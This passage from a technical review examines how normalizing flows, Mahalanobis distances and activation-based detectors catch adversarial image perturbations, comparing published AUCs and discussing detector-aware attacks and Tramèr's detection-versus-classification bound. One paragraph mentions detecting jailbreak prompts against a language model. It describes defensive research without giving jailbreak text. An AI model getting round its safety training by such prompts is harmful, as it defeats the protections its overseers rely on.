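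They then ran PGD against the likelihood itself, looking for changes that make an image as unlikely as possible under Glow. The results for CIFAR-10 are averages over the test set:

| Budget (intensity levels) | BPD of ordinary Glow | BPD of Glow trained on clean and attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 |

With a budget of one level, the perturbation has a squared length of at most 0.047, about the same as a typical CW change. Yet it raises the BPD by 2.9, which means the log-likelihood drops by about 6,200 nats. A CW change is therefore large enough to lower Glow's likelihood by an obvious amount if it is in the right direction.

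However, these attacks target the likelihood, and there is no reason to expect an attack on a classifier to perturb images in the same directions. For RealNVP trained on celebrity faces, random noise with a budget of 8 raised the average from 2.9 to 5.8 BPD, while 50 steps of the attack on the likelihood raised it to 24.9. An attack on a classifier could reduce the likelihood more or less than noise does.

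The last column of the table shows the effect of training Glow on equal numbers of clean images and images attacked in this way. Pope and colleagues propose this training to make the likelihood more robust. It may well be the wrong choice for detecting attacks on a classifier, because it trains the model to assign higher likelihoods to images with small changes that would otherwise make them very unlikely.

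### Does failure on unfamiliar data carry over?

Likelihood has often failed to detect images from unfamiliar datasets. These failures have different causes, some of which matter much less for small changes to familiar images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known failure, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 BPD and SVHN images 2.389, so the unfamiliar images had a log-likelihood about 2,300 nats higher on average. A Glow trained on clothing also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same reversal. von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021), in *DAAIN*, found a similar problem with a flow fitted to a network's internal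 activations.

On SVHN, the latent term was slightly lower, mostly as expected, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. The volume term doesn't fully explain the reversal, which persisted when Nalisnick and colleagues made that term the same for every image. They attribute the reversal in such flows to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model.

The normal model shows how variance can do this. If the model expects a standard deviation of s in some direction and the test images have s′, their average log-likelihood differs from that of ordinary images by

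$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{s'^2}{s^2}\right)$$

Images with half the training data's standard deviation in all 3,072 directions gain about 1,150 nats of log-likelihood. Smooth, low-contrast images can therefore have a higher likelihood than the training data. Adversarial images need not show the same effect, because a change unrelated to the image adds variation and should lower the likelihood on average. An attack that happens to remove fine detail could still raise it.

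But the failure does carry over in another way, because differences between clean photographs can make an attack hard to detect, as they can with the velocity scores. An attacked picture of plain sky may still have a higher likelihood than a clean picture of foliage.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces this failure to what coupling layers learn. To get a high likelihood, a layer has to predict the values it changes from those it leaves unchanged. In many layers, the two sets of values belong to neighbouring pixels, which have similar colours in almost any image. A flow trained on clothing can therefore predict the pixels of a handwritten digit well without having learned anything about what either kind of image shows.

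This should help to detect attacks, which usually leave the subject of the picture unchanged but disturb the fine relations between pixels. If a model's prediction errors were normally distributed and equally large everywhere, 3 BPD would correspond to an error of about two intensity levels per value. That is smaller than a PGD change of up to eight levels but larger than a CW change of about one level.

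Kirichenko and colleagues also found that layers pass information to each other. They made a flow in which each layer masked half the image, so most predictions could not rely on neighbouring pixels. The second layer still reconstructed the top half of a digit almost perfectly, because the first had encoded that half in the bottom one. Similarly, later layers could predict an adversarial perturbation from information that earlier layers had passed on, which would weaken the detection signal.

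Their remedies push the flow towards the content of the image, either by limiting the capacity of the networks inside the coupling layers or by training the flow on high-level features. Both improve the detection of unfamiliar subjects, but limiting capacity could make attack detection worse if it leaves the flow less sensitive to fine detail. Training on high-level features may avoid this problem, since an attack has to change what the classifier computes.

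Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that likelihood can fail to detect anomalies even under a perfect model, because a density depends on how the data is represented. For example, storing the square root of every pixel value loses no information but changes the volume term. An image with every value near 0.5 then gains about 1,065 nats relative to one with every value near 0.25, which can be enough to reverse their ranking by likelihood. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that using likelihood to detect anomalies relies on strong assumptions that people rarely state.

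The choice of representation has much less effect on the change in log-likelihood caused by a small adversarial perturbation, because the volume correction is nearly the same for an image and its attacked copy. If PGD raises and lowers pixel values near 0.5 by 8/255 equally often, taking square roots changes the drop in log-likelihood by only about 3 nats. But a detector doesn't have the clean copy, so it has to compare the input with other clean images. The choice of representation can greatly change how much their likelihoods vary.

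### The proposed repairs

Most corrections to the likelihood score are meant to remove variation between images that is unrelated to whether an input is unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) tested several of these corrections on adversarial images, using Glow models trained on clean data.

The typicality test uses a fact about high-dimensional normal distributions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples lie there. Nearly all have a length close to √3072, or 55.4. The test therefore flags latent vectors that are either too short or too long:

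$$s(x) = \left|\,\|f(x)\| - \sqrt{3072}\,\right|$$

A two-sided test catches unusually likely inputs as well as unusually unlikely ones, but if the direction of the shift is already known, it detects somewhat fewer adversarial examples than a one-sided test. When the mean scores of clean and adversarial inputs are three standard deviations apart, the TPR at a 1% FPR falls from 75% with the one-sided test to 66% with the two-sided test.

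*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies the same idea to the average likelihood of a batch. With Glow trained on SVHN, the test rejected 98% of pairs of CIFAR-10 images and only 1% of SVHN pairs. The test fails when the two sets of images have similar likelihoods, as CIFAR-10 images and celebrity faces did under a Glow trained on the faces. Attacks that change an image only slightly are likely to cause the same problem.

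The likelihood ratio compares two models by taking log p(x) − log p_0(x). The background model p_0 is trained on images with added random noise, so common image statistics should cancel. If p_0 were trained on attacked images instead, the result would be the ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Osada and colleagues added the noise with a probability of 0.15, and such noise is probably a poor imitation of a faint attack.

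The complexity correction compares the likelihood with the size of the image as a PNG file, so that a smooth image doesn't score higher just because it is simple. Fine adversarial changes also make the PNG larger, so the correction may remove some of the signal needed to detect them. A fourth method, WAIC, averages the log-likelihoods of five Glow models and subtracts their variance.

The AUCs below are for CIFAR-10, with 1,024 clean and 1,024 attacked images. PGD attacks had budgets of 2/256 or 8/256, and CW attacks had a confidence κ of 0 or 10.

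| Detection score | PGD, 2/256 | PGD, 8/256 | CW, κ = 0 | CW, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 59.1% | 76.1% | 52.3% | 54.4% |
| Complexity correction | 60.7% | 98.8% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| WAIC | 41.8% | 73.2% | 47.9% | 46.1% |
| Latent typicality | 75.2% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

The typicality test and the complexity correction work very well on PGD at the usual budget and much less well at a quarter of it. At the smaller budget, the typicality test's AUC of 75.2% would mean a TPR of about 9% at a 1% FPR under the equal-variance normal model. On CW, none of the four is much better than chance. Osada and colleagues don't report the plain likelihood, so the table doesn't show how much the repairs improve on it. Nobody seems to have published the AUC of a plain image-space flow likelihood on these two attacks.

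The typicality result for PGD indicates that most of the unwanted variation in likelihood between clean images probably comes from the volume term, which the typicality test ignores. Osada and colleagues report a median latent length of 63.87 for PGD images, compared with about 55.4 for clean ones. The greater length lowers the latent term by about 500 nats, a third of the rough 1,500-nat spread estimated for PixelCNN. The test can reach an AUC of 99% only if the latent lengths of clean images vary much less than the gap between clean and PGD images.

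Osada and colleagues split the latent vector into two parts, with 2,688 and 384 entries. CW tended to make the first part longer and the second slightly shorter. These changes cancelled in the total length, so the test missed CW. Scoring the parts separately might recover some of the signal, but Osada and colleagues didn't test this.

### Errors in the round trip

Osada and colleagues' own method does detect CW. It turns an image into a latent vector, turns the vector back into an image and measures the difference:

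$$R(x) = \|x - f^{-1}(f(x))\|$$

With exact arithmetic this would be zero for every input, but computers round their results, and the inverse can magnify the rounding errors. Osada and colleagues argue that the density changes abruptly just off the data manifold, so the flow has to stretch space very strongly there and the errors grow.

On CIFAR-10, this score had AUCs of 91.7% and 94.6% for PGD at the smaller and larger budgets, and 96.1% and 95.1% for CW at κ = 0 and κ = 10. On TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, all four AUCs were between 92% and 94%. On CIFAR-10, a version that also shifts the latent vector when its length is unusual raised the AUC for the larger PGD budget from 94.6% to 99.9% but lowered the AUC for CW at κ = 0 from 96.1% to 95.0%.

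These are the best results on CW for any clean-trained flow score discussed here, but they need independent confirmation. On CIFAR-10, the attack with the smallest changes has the highest AUC, the opposite of almost every other result. The manifold argument could explain this, since it depends more on whether an image leaves the manifold than on how far it moves. A more mundane possibility is that clean images have whole-number intensity levels and attacked images don't, which could affect rounding. The description of the attacks doesn't mention rounding the images back to whole levels. Repeating the test with rounded images and with different numerical precision would help decide between these explanations.

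### A security use with larger changes

*FlowGuard* shows that a flow-matching likelihood can detect unwanted inputs when they look very different from ordinary ones. It protects against model stealing, in which someone sends a classifier many queries and trains a copy on the answers. The attacks it tests, MAZE and DisGUIDE, use a neural network to generate queries from noise. Unlike adversarial examples, these queries don't have to stay close to real photographs.

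The detector computes the log-likelihood of each query under a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and blocks those below a threshold set on legitimate images. The test used 200 attack queries and 200 clean images for each attack:

| Attack | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 0.92 | 96.5% | 17% |
| DisGUIDE | 1.00 | 100% | 17% |

Spreading the queries over 100 client accounts did not change the detector's true positive rate (TPR), because it scores each query separately. The same change reduced the TPR of PRADA, which looks for unusual patterns in each client's queries, from 84% to zero on MAZE.

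At an FPR of 17%, the detector would block about one legitimate query in six. For DisGUIDE, the AUC of 1.00 means a lower threshold could have avoided nearly all of these false alarms and still caught nearly every attack. A threshold for MAZE is harder to choose because some of its queries have likelihoods as high as those of clean images.

*FlowGuard* also lists the log-likelihoods of ten queries. The five clean images scored between 8,479 and 16,886, and the five MAZE queries scored between −1,504 and −1,349. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the MAZE queries have about 8.7 BPD, more than the 8 BPD of an uncompressed image. The clean image with the highest likelihood has only 0.07 BPD, which would mean compressing a photograph to an implausible 27 bytes or so. The absolute values therefore probably contain large errors, even though the ranking is useful.

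The five clean scores alone span 8,400 nats. A PGD attack that lowered the log-likelihood by 1,510 nats, as in the earlier example, would be hard to distinguish from this normal variation, but the MAZE queries score almost 10,000 nats below the lowest-scoring clean image.

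## Flows fitted to a classifier's internal activations

A CW attack changes an image's pixels much less than one clean photograph differs from another, but it changes the classifier's answer. This small change must therefore become important somewhere between the input and the label. A detector can look for it there by modelling the classifier's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

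The difference between an adversarial image and its original doesn't have to grow much at any one layer to end up large. If each of 50 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would be 117 times as large at the end. Detection depends on the size of this difference relative to the natural variation between clean images, and the classifier may reduce that variation. To label trucks correctly, it has to discard much of what makes one truck look different from another, so clean images of trucks should become more alike in the later layers.

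If an attack makes the network label a truck as a ship, the final activations may look like those of an ordinary ship. The best evidence of the attack may then be in the earlier layers, where the activations don't yet fully resemble those of the wrong class.

### The Gaussian model of features

The simplest way to model activations is with a normal distribution for each class. Its best-known use in detection comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. At several layers, they average each channel over all positions in the image, which leaves a fairly short feature vector f(x). From clean training images they compute the mean vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The detection score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

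$$D(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

In a direction where clean features have standard deviation s, a shift of size a adds a²/s² to the distance. Even a tiny shift can therefore add an arbitrarily large amount if s is small enough, whereas its effect on FlowPure's velocity score is bounded.

Lee and colleagues justify the normal model by its connection to the classifier's last layer. If the classes are equally common and really do follow normal distributions with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives

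$$\log P(c \mid f) = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{a term equal for all classes}$$

This is linear in f, like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Labelling each test image by its nearest class mean was also about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

Neither argument shows that the distance will detect attacks. The quadratic term fᵀΣ⁻¹f is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes, but it is a large part of the distance the detector measures. A classifier can therefore be very accurate even if its features are far from normal.

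Lee and colleagues combine the layers by training a logistic regression on clean and attacked images to choose a weight for each layer. They use the same images to tune a preprocessing step, which shifts every input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it. They compute the class means and the covariance from clean data alone. The AUCs below are for a ResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10.

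| Test attack | Tuned on the same attack | Tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| BIM | 99.57% | 98.91% |
| DeepFool | 91.57% | 78.06% |
| CW | 95.84% | 93.90% |

The detector tuned on FGSM scored only about two points lower on CW than the one tuned on CW, perhaps because the attack examples determine so little of the detector. On a second network, DenseNet, the FGSM-tuned version did slightly better on CW than the CW-tuned one. On the ResNet, the FGSM-tuned version transferred clearly less well to DeepFool.

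The CW result is far above the AUCs of about 50% that Osada and colleagues found for typicality and other corrections to pixel likelihood. The gap is large enough to suggest that activations contain useful evidence, even though the tests used different classifiers and attack settings and those corrections were not trained on attack examples.

The paper's introduction describes the 95.8% as the share of CW attacks detected at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table lists it as an AUC. Under the equal-variance normal model, an AUC of 95.8% would mean detecting about 79% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and about 55% at 1%.

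The method is still used on newer kinds of model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a language model's internal representations to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety training. One family of jailbreak prompts had distances well separated from those of legitimate prompts, even though the legitimate set included plainly worded harmful requests. The detector therefore responds to signs of manipulation and not simply to a harmful topic.

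### Residual Flow: correcting the Gaussian

A Gaussian model is already a simple normalizing flow. Suppose a flow can only stretch, rotate and shift a standard normal vector z, so that x = Az + b. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, show that maximum likelihood sets b to the mean of the data and AAᵀ to their covariance. The squared length of the latent vector is then

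$$\|A^{-1}(x-b)\|^2 = (x-b)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-b)$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. A more flexible flow can start from this solution and learn whatever the Gaussian gets wrong.

Here is a case where it gets a lot wrong. Let one feature x_1 follow a standard normal distribution, and let a second feature x_2 equal x_1² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features are uncorrelated, and the fitted Gaussian has its centre at (0, 1). The Mahalanobis distance there is zero, so the point looks perfectly ordinary. But clean data with x_1 = 0 have x_2 close to 0, which puts the point ten standard deviations away from them. A coupling layer can correct this by computing

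$$z_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1^2}{0.1}$$

Zisselman and Tamar put ten such non-linear blocks after the linear step. They initialize the last layer of each block's internal networks to zero, so the blocks do nothing at first and the model is exactly Gaussian. They then freeze the linear step and train the blocks on clean features until the likelihood of held-out data stops improving. Each class has its own flow at each layer of the classifier, so CIFAR-100 needs a hundred flows per layer.

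Training was much steadier when the flow started from the Gaussian. In a test that used only the first layer of a CIFAR-100 classifier to detect images from TinyImageNet, this flow's AUC rose from the Gaussian's 97.0% to 98.4%. An ordinary non-linear flow began well below the Gaussian, improved erratically and ended at the same 97.0%.

The paper tests only how well the detector recognises images from unfamiliar datasets, so it gives no results on adversarial inputs despite the connection to attack detection. FGSM images are used only in one version of the tuning, to train the logistic regression that weights the layers and to help set the preprocessing strength. The other version tunes on separate images from the unfamiliar dataset. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images caught at a 5% FPR, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

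| Unfamiliar images | Tuned on | Mahalanobis | Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| TinyImageNet | FGSM | 56.7% | 77.5% |
| LSUN | LSUN | 90.9% | 96.2% |
| LSUN | FGSM | 38.4% | 70.4% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 56.7% to 77.5%, comes from the version tuned on FGSM examples. Both methods do much worse with this tuning, so the layers most useful for detecting an FGSM attack are probably not the ones most useful for detecting an unfamiliar photograph. The flow's advantage is also much larger when the tuning examples are not the kind being detected.

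A better model of clean features should make unusual ones easier to notice, so I would expect the flow to help detect attacks too, though it is hard to guess how much. Zisselman and Tamar already had FGSM images and a trained detector, so testing this directly would have taken little extra work.

### DAAIN: a flow on sampled activations

von Baußnern and colleagues did test a flow on attacked inputs, with mostly poor results. Their detector, DAAIN, protects an image segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a picture as road, person, car and so on. The network is ESPNet, and the pictures are street scenes from Cityscapes, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for testing.

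The main difficulty is the number of activations, which is far too large for a flow to model directly. DAAIN handles this by looking at a small, fixed sample:

1. Run an image through ESPNet, record the activations of every layer and enlarge each layer's output to the size of the input. Stacked together, these form a three-dimensional block of numbers.
2. Read the block at positions chosen once by blue-noise sampling, which picks random points but keeps them a minimum distance apart. A minimum distance of 64 gives 1,784 values, and 128 gives 262.
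3. Pass these values through an affine normalizing flow, built from coupling layers and trained only on clean images, to get a latent vector z.
4. Compute a distance score from z and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

Sampling so few positions is reasonable because a change in one part of an image can spread to distant activations as it passes through the network. Keeping the positions secret is meant to make the detector harder to attack.

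von Baußnern and colleagues first tried log-likelihood alone. The flow did not reliably give lower likelihoods to attacked or otherwise altered images, although their likelihoods were distributed differently from those of clean ones. The volume term can't be to blame, because this flow used a design called GIN, which leaves volumes unchanged. Its log-likelihood depends only on the length of the latent vector.

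They therefore used the flow to extract features and compared several scores based on z. The mean squared entry, which is the latent part of the likelihood, had an average AUC of 0.67. A histogram score did better, at 0.72. It estimates how often each latent entry falls in each range of values, then adds up log(1/frequency) over all entries. This helps if the flow has fitted some entries badly. If one entry has a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images instead of 1, a value of 2 is much more suspicious than its square suggests.

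The Mahalanobis distance in latent space averaged only 0.57, and one likely reason is the shortage of data. For normally distributed data, a covariance matrix estimated from 2,975 samples in 1,784 dimensions is so unreliable that the squared distance of a new clean image is, on average, about 2.5 times that of a training image. Lee and colleagues had 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and far fewer features.

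The table below shows the best results for each kind of change. The success rate measures how strongly the change disrupted ESPNet's output, pixel by pixel. The last column is the share of clean images the detector wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the altered ones, so a detector guessing at random would score 95%.

| Change to the image | Success rate per pixel | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
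| Fog | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Vertical flip | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Frost | 0.301 | 0.850 | 59.1% |
| Colour changes | 0.135 | 0.667 | 86.0% |
| Single-step gradient sign, target "road" | 0.752 | 0.848 | 51.0% |
| Iterated gradient sign, no target | 0.728 | 0.574 | 87.0% |
| Iterated gradient sign, target "person" | 0.313 | 0.517 | 92.7% |
| Universal perturbation (one pattern for all images) | 0.359 | 0.568 | 87.8% |

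DAAIN easily detects foggy or upside-down street images, but it barely detects three of the four attacks. With 500 clean and 500 attacked images, a random score would often have an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54, so an AUC of 0.517 is not evidence of detection.

The single-step attack and the untargeted iterated attack disrupted ESPNet about equally, but DAAIN detected them with AUCs of 0.848 and 0.574, respectively. The single-step attack had a budget of 0.02, twice that of the iterated attacks. DAAIN thus seems to respond more to the size of the pixel change than to the damage it does, which is disappointing for a detector that uses the network's internal activations. Sampling may be partly responsible, because the 1,784 sampled values can easily miss the activations that matter most.

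von Baußnern and colleagues say they chose the best configuration separately for each task, which would normally flatter the results. In this case it made almost no difference to the AUCs. The eight values average 0.753, the same as the best single configuration. But they compared many configurations on the test images themselves, so even that average may be a little high. They also allowed a different threshold for each kind of change, which makes the false positive rates optimistic.

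One simpler baseline outperforms DAAIN on both the universal perturbation and frost if low confidence counts as suspicious, which is the more usual choice. The baseline's score is the network's highest confidence at any pixel. Its AUC is 0.327 on the universal perturbation and 0.000 on frost when high confidence counts as suspicious, and reversing the score raises these to 0.673 and 1.000.

The authors call the work preliminary and acknowledge that its false positive rate may rule out direct use.

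### The classifier's own layers as a transport

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, use the mathematics of flows without training a separate flow. Many image classifiers consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

$$x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m)$$

This has the same form as one step of a numerical solver for dx/dt = v(x,t), with the block number m in place of time. One can therefore think of the classifier as moving each image through space until a final linear layer can separate the classes. An attacked image starts close to a clean one but ends up in another class, so at some block it has to move differently from the clean image.

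For each block, the detector records the average squared entry of r_m(x_m) and the cosine of the angle between r_m(x_m) and a vector of ones. The first number is a velocity score much like FlowPure's, but computed at every block instead of once. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones using these numbers. For ResNeXt-50, the forest uses only 32 numbers per image.

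This flow is not generative, because the classifier learns only to separate classes and can't generate images or assign them a likelihood. Its training also doesn't define a normal velocity, so the random forest has to learn that from attack examples.

Karkar and colleagues tested the detector against eight attacks, all made without knowledge of it. They trained it either on the attack used in the test or, to measure transfer, on FGM, a single-step gradient attack. They also tested a Mahalanobis detector under the same conditions. The table gives accuracies on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

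| Attack | Transport, same attack | Transport, trained on FGM | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 94.10% | 89.32% | 82.08% | 77.34% |
| AutoAttack | 88.88% | 85.10% | 80.46% | 72.12% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 91.02% | 91.50% | 80.12% |
| CW | 98.04% | 93.18% | 85.58% | 79.92% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.94% | 93.00% | 85.50% | 79.70% |

The detector does better on CW and DeepFool than on APGD, while most pixel-based scores show the reverse. CW and DeepFool both stop near the decision boundary, where clean images may rarely end up, and the activations leading there may be unusual even though the pixels barely change. If so, a CW attack set to produce a more confident wrong answer could be harder to detect this way. This explanation is tentative because the Mahalanobis results of Lee and colleagues don't show the same pattern.

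Accuracy understates how well the detector catches successful attacks, because the test also includes attacked images that failed to fool the classifier. When trained on AutoAttack, the detector caught every successful AutoAttack image at a false positive rate of 1.9%. Nearly all of its mistakes were therefore on failed attacks, which made up about a fifth of the attacked images. Lee and colleagues tested only successful attacks, which may partly explain why their Mahalanobis results look better than those in the table.

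A third detector in the comparison, which uses statistics of the image itself, shows why activations may be worth the extra effort. It is 93.86% accurate on CW when trained on CW, but only 50.84% accurate on CW when trained on FGM, which is about the same as guessing.

Using activations doesn't guarantee that a detector transfers well to attacks it wasn't trained on, however. On CIFAR-100, with a different network, the transport detector's accuracy on CW was 97.04% when trained on CW but 78.18% when trained on FGM. The Mahalanobis detector reached 76.44% in the same transfer test, so the transport detector had lost most of its advantage.

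Karkar and colleagues also tried to make attacks easier to detect by changing the classifier's training. They penalise the total squared length of the corrections r_m, so the network learns to separate the classes while moving images as little as possible. They prove that, under certain assumptions, similar clean images then move in similar ways. The guarantee weakens for inputs further from the clean data, so attacked images could move differently, but the proof doesn't show that they do. A faintly perturbed image is no further from the clean data than the size of its perturbation, so the guarantee may weaken very little for it.

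On CIFAR-10, this training raised the classifier's accuracy from 92.52% to 93.52%. It also improved detection of APGD from 94.10% to 97.50% when the detector had trained on APGD. But for a detector trained on FGM, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 75.2% on CW and from 91.0% to 75.5% on DeepFool. Karkar and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the features of the training attack less varied, so the random forest learns to recognize too narrow a range of attacks. On these figures, an operator who can't predict the attack would be better off with the ordinary classifier.

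## Attackers who know about the detector

Almost all the detection results so far come from attackers who tried to fool the classifier and paid no attention to the detection score. A detector-aware attacker also has to keep that score below the threshold τ. For a clean image x with label y, the detector holds against every such attacker only if

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\; C(x+\delta)\neq y} s(x+\delta) > \tau$$

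To be secure against an attacker who knows about it, the detector must score every misclassified image within the perturbation budget above τ. A test with an attack that ignores the detector checks only the one image the attack produces for each input. A TPR of 99% on PGD means that 99% of PGD's images scored above τ, but other misclassified images nearby could still score below it.

FlowPure's PGD-trained flow separates PGD images at 8/255 from clean ones but has trouble detecting CW images, whose changes are typically much smaller. Some misclassified images within the 8/255 budget therefore probably get scores typical of clean images, even though PGD detection looks perfect at that budget.

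A larger perturbation budget makes PGD easier to detect when the attack ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector is never easier to detect with a larger budget, because a limit of 8/255 per value still allows every change that fits within 4/255.

An attacker who knows about the detector can follow the gradients of both velocity and likelihood scores, and can move likelihoods a long way in either direction. The earlier figures showed that optimised changes can give ordinary images extremely low likelihoods under Glow. Pope and colleagues also raised the likelihood of a random noise image until it had only 4.2 bits per dimension, not far from the 3.4 that Glow gives to clean CIFAR-10 images. TCCM's guarantee, as noted earlier, doesn't help against adversarial examples.

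Carlini and Wagner examined ten early detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties people had believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them. In *AdvFlow*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) showed that adversarial inputs generated with a flow model can be harder to catch with detectors that rely on attacked images following a different distribution from clean ones.

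### FlowPure's purifier under white-box attack

Collaert and colleagues tested their purifier against two attacks with gradient access to both the purifier and the classifier, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. BPDA relies on approximate gradients. DiffHammer, the stronger attack, was designed for purifiers based on diffusion models. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | BPDA, average | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, worst case |
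|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, PGD-trained | 13.34% | 1.17% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, CW-trained | 23.43% | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 73.95% | 43.12% | 21.87% |
| DiffPure | 71.74% | 40.64% | 17.70% |

Each figure is a mean over three runs on 512 images, so 1.17% is about six images. The same PGD-trained purifier had 92.23% accuracy against PGD when the attacker didn't know about it.

The average and the worst case differ only for purifiers that use randomness. Collaert and colleagues submitted each attacked image ten times. The average is the mean accuracy over those submissions, while the worst case counts an image as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong even once. If every image had the same independent 43.12% chance of being classified correctly on each submission, only about 0.02% would be classified correctly all ten times. The actual figure is 21.87%, so the failures are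 concentrated in certain images. Randomness also lowers accuracy without an attack, since the Gaussian variant gets only 74.59% of clean images right all ten times.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. As Collaert and colleagues raised the initial noise share from 10% to 20%, average accuracy under DiffHammer rose from 32.44% to a peak of 44.35%, then fell to 43.50%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.65% to 85.20% over the same range. They conclude that none of the purifiers they tested is practical against an attacker with full gradient access.

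All of these results concern the purifier, and the paper reports no detector-aware test of the velocity score. The DiffHammer images may well have had high velocity scores, since the attack wasn't designed to keep them low. A system that used the flow for both detection and purification might have caught many of them. But the velocity score is deterministic, so it lacks the randomness that seems to have helped the Gaussian purifier.

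DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, which is close to the BPDA figure in the table and 30 points above the DiffHammer average. A detector-aware test with a weak attack could overstate a detector's robustness just as badly.

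### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the difference in difficulty between detecting an attack and correctly classifying the attacked image is smaller than it seems.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an attacked image x' within ε/2 of x, the new classifier works as follows:

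1. If the detector accepts x', use the label it comes with.
2. Otherwise, search all the images within ε/2 of x' for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x' and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image it finds is also within ε/2 of x', so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The original system labels every accepted image in that range correctly, so the new classifier is right too. The argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including L2 and L-infinity. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

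Robust detection at ε gives robust classification at ε/2, with at least the same accuracy. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, which rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Detection's advantage is therefore a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

The construction does not limit computation. For a detector that is robust at 8/255, step 2 must search all changes of up to four levels either way in each of 3,072 values. That is about 10^2931 images, too many to check.

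Tramèr argues that his construction is relevant to practical detectors even though the resulting classifier would take too much computation to run. The construction needs no more training data than the original detector, and the available evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but fails on new ones. Tramèr accepts that this doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has shown that unlimited computation at test time couldn't help.

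The result is most useful for checking large claims. For 14 published detectors, Tramèr compared the claimed robustness at ε with that of the best classifiers he could find at ε/2. In 12 cases, the detector's results implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. For example, the published results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector imply at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, where the best robust classifier in the comparison had 59%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, while he treated their results as if they covered every attack.

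The same calculation shows how to read FlowPure's near-perfect detection of PGD. Suppose the detector has a TPR of 99% at a 1% FPR for a budget of 8/255. The classifier is wrong on 4.19% of clean images, so the total error is at most

$$\underbrace{1\%}_{\text{false alarms}} + \underbrace{1\%}_{\text{missed attacks}} + \underbrace{4.19\%}_{\text{clean errors}} = 6.19\%$$

If this held for every attack within the budget, it would imply a classifier with about 94% accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. Collaert and colleagues claim near-perfect detection only for PGD attacks that don't take the detector into account, which is consistent with the theorem. Extending that claim to all attacks at 8/255 would also imply a breakthrough in robust classification.

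The check needs a false positive rate and the true positive rate at the same threshold. Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose papers report only an AUC, which would also exclude many of the flow-based results in the earlier sections.

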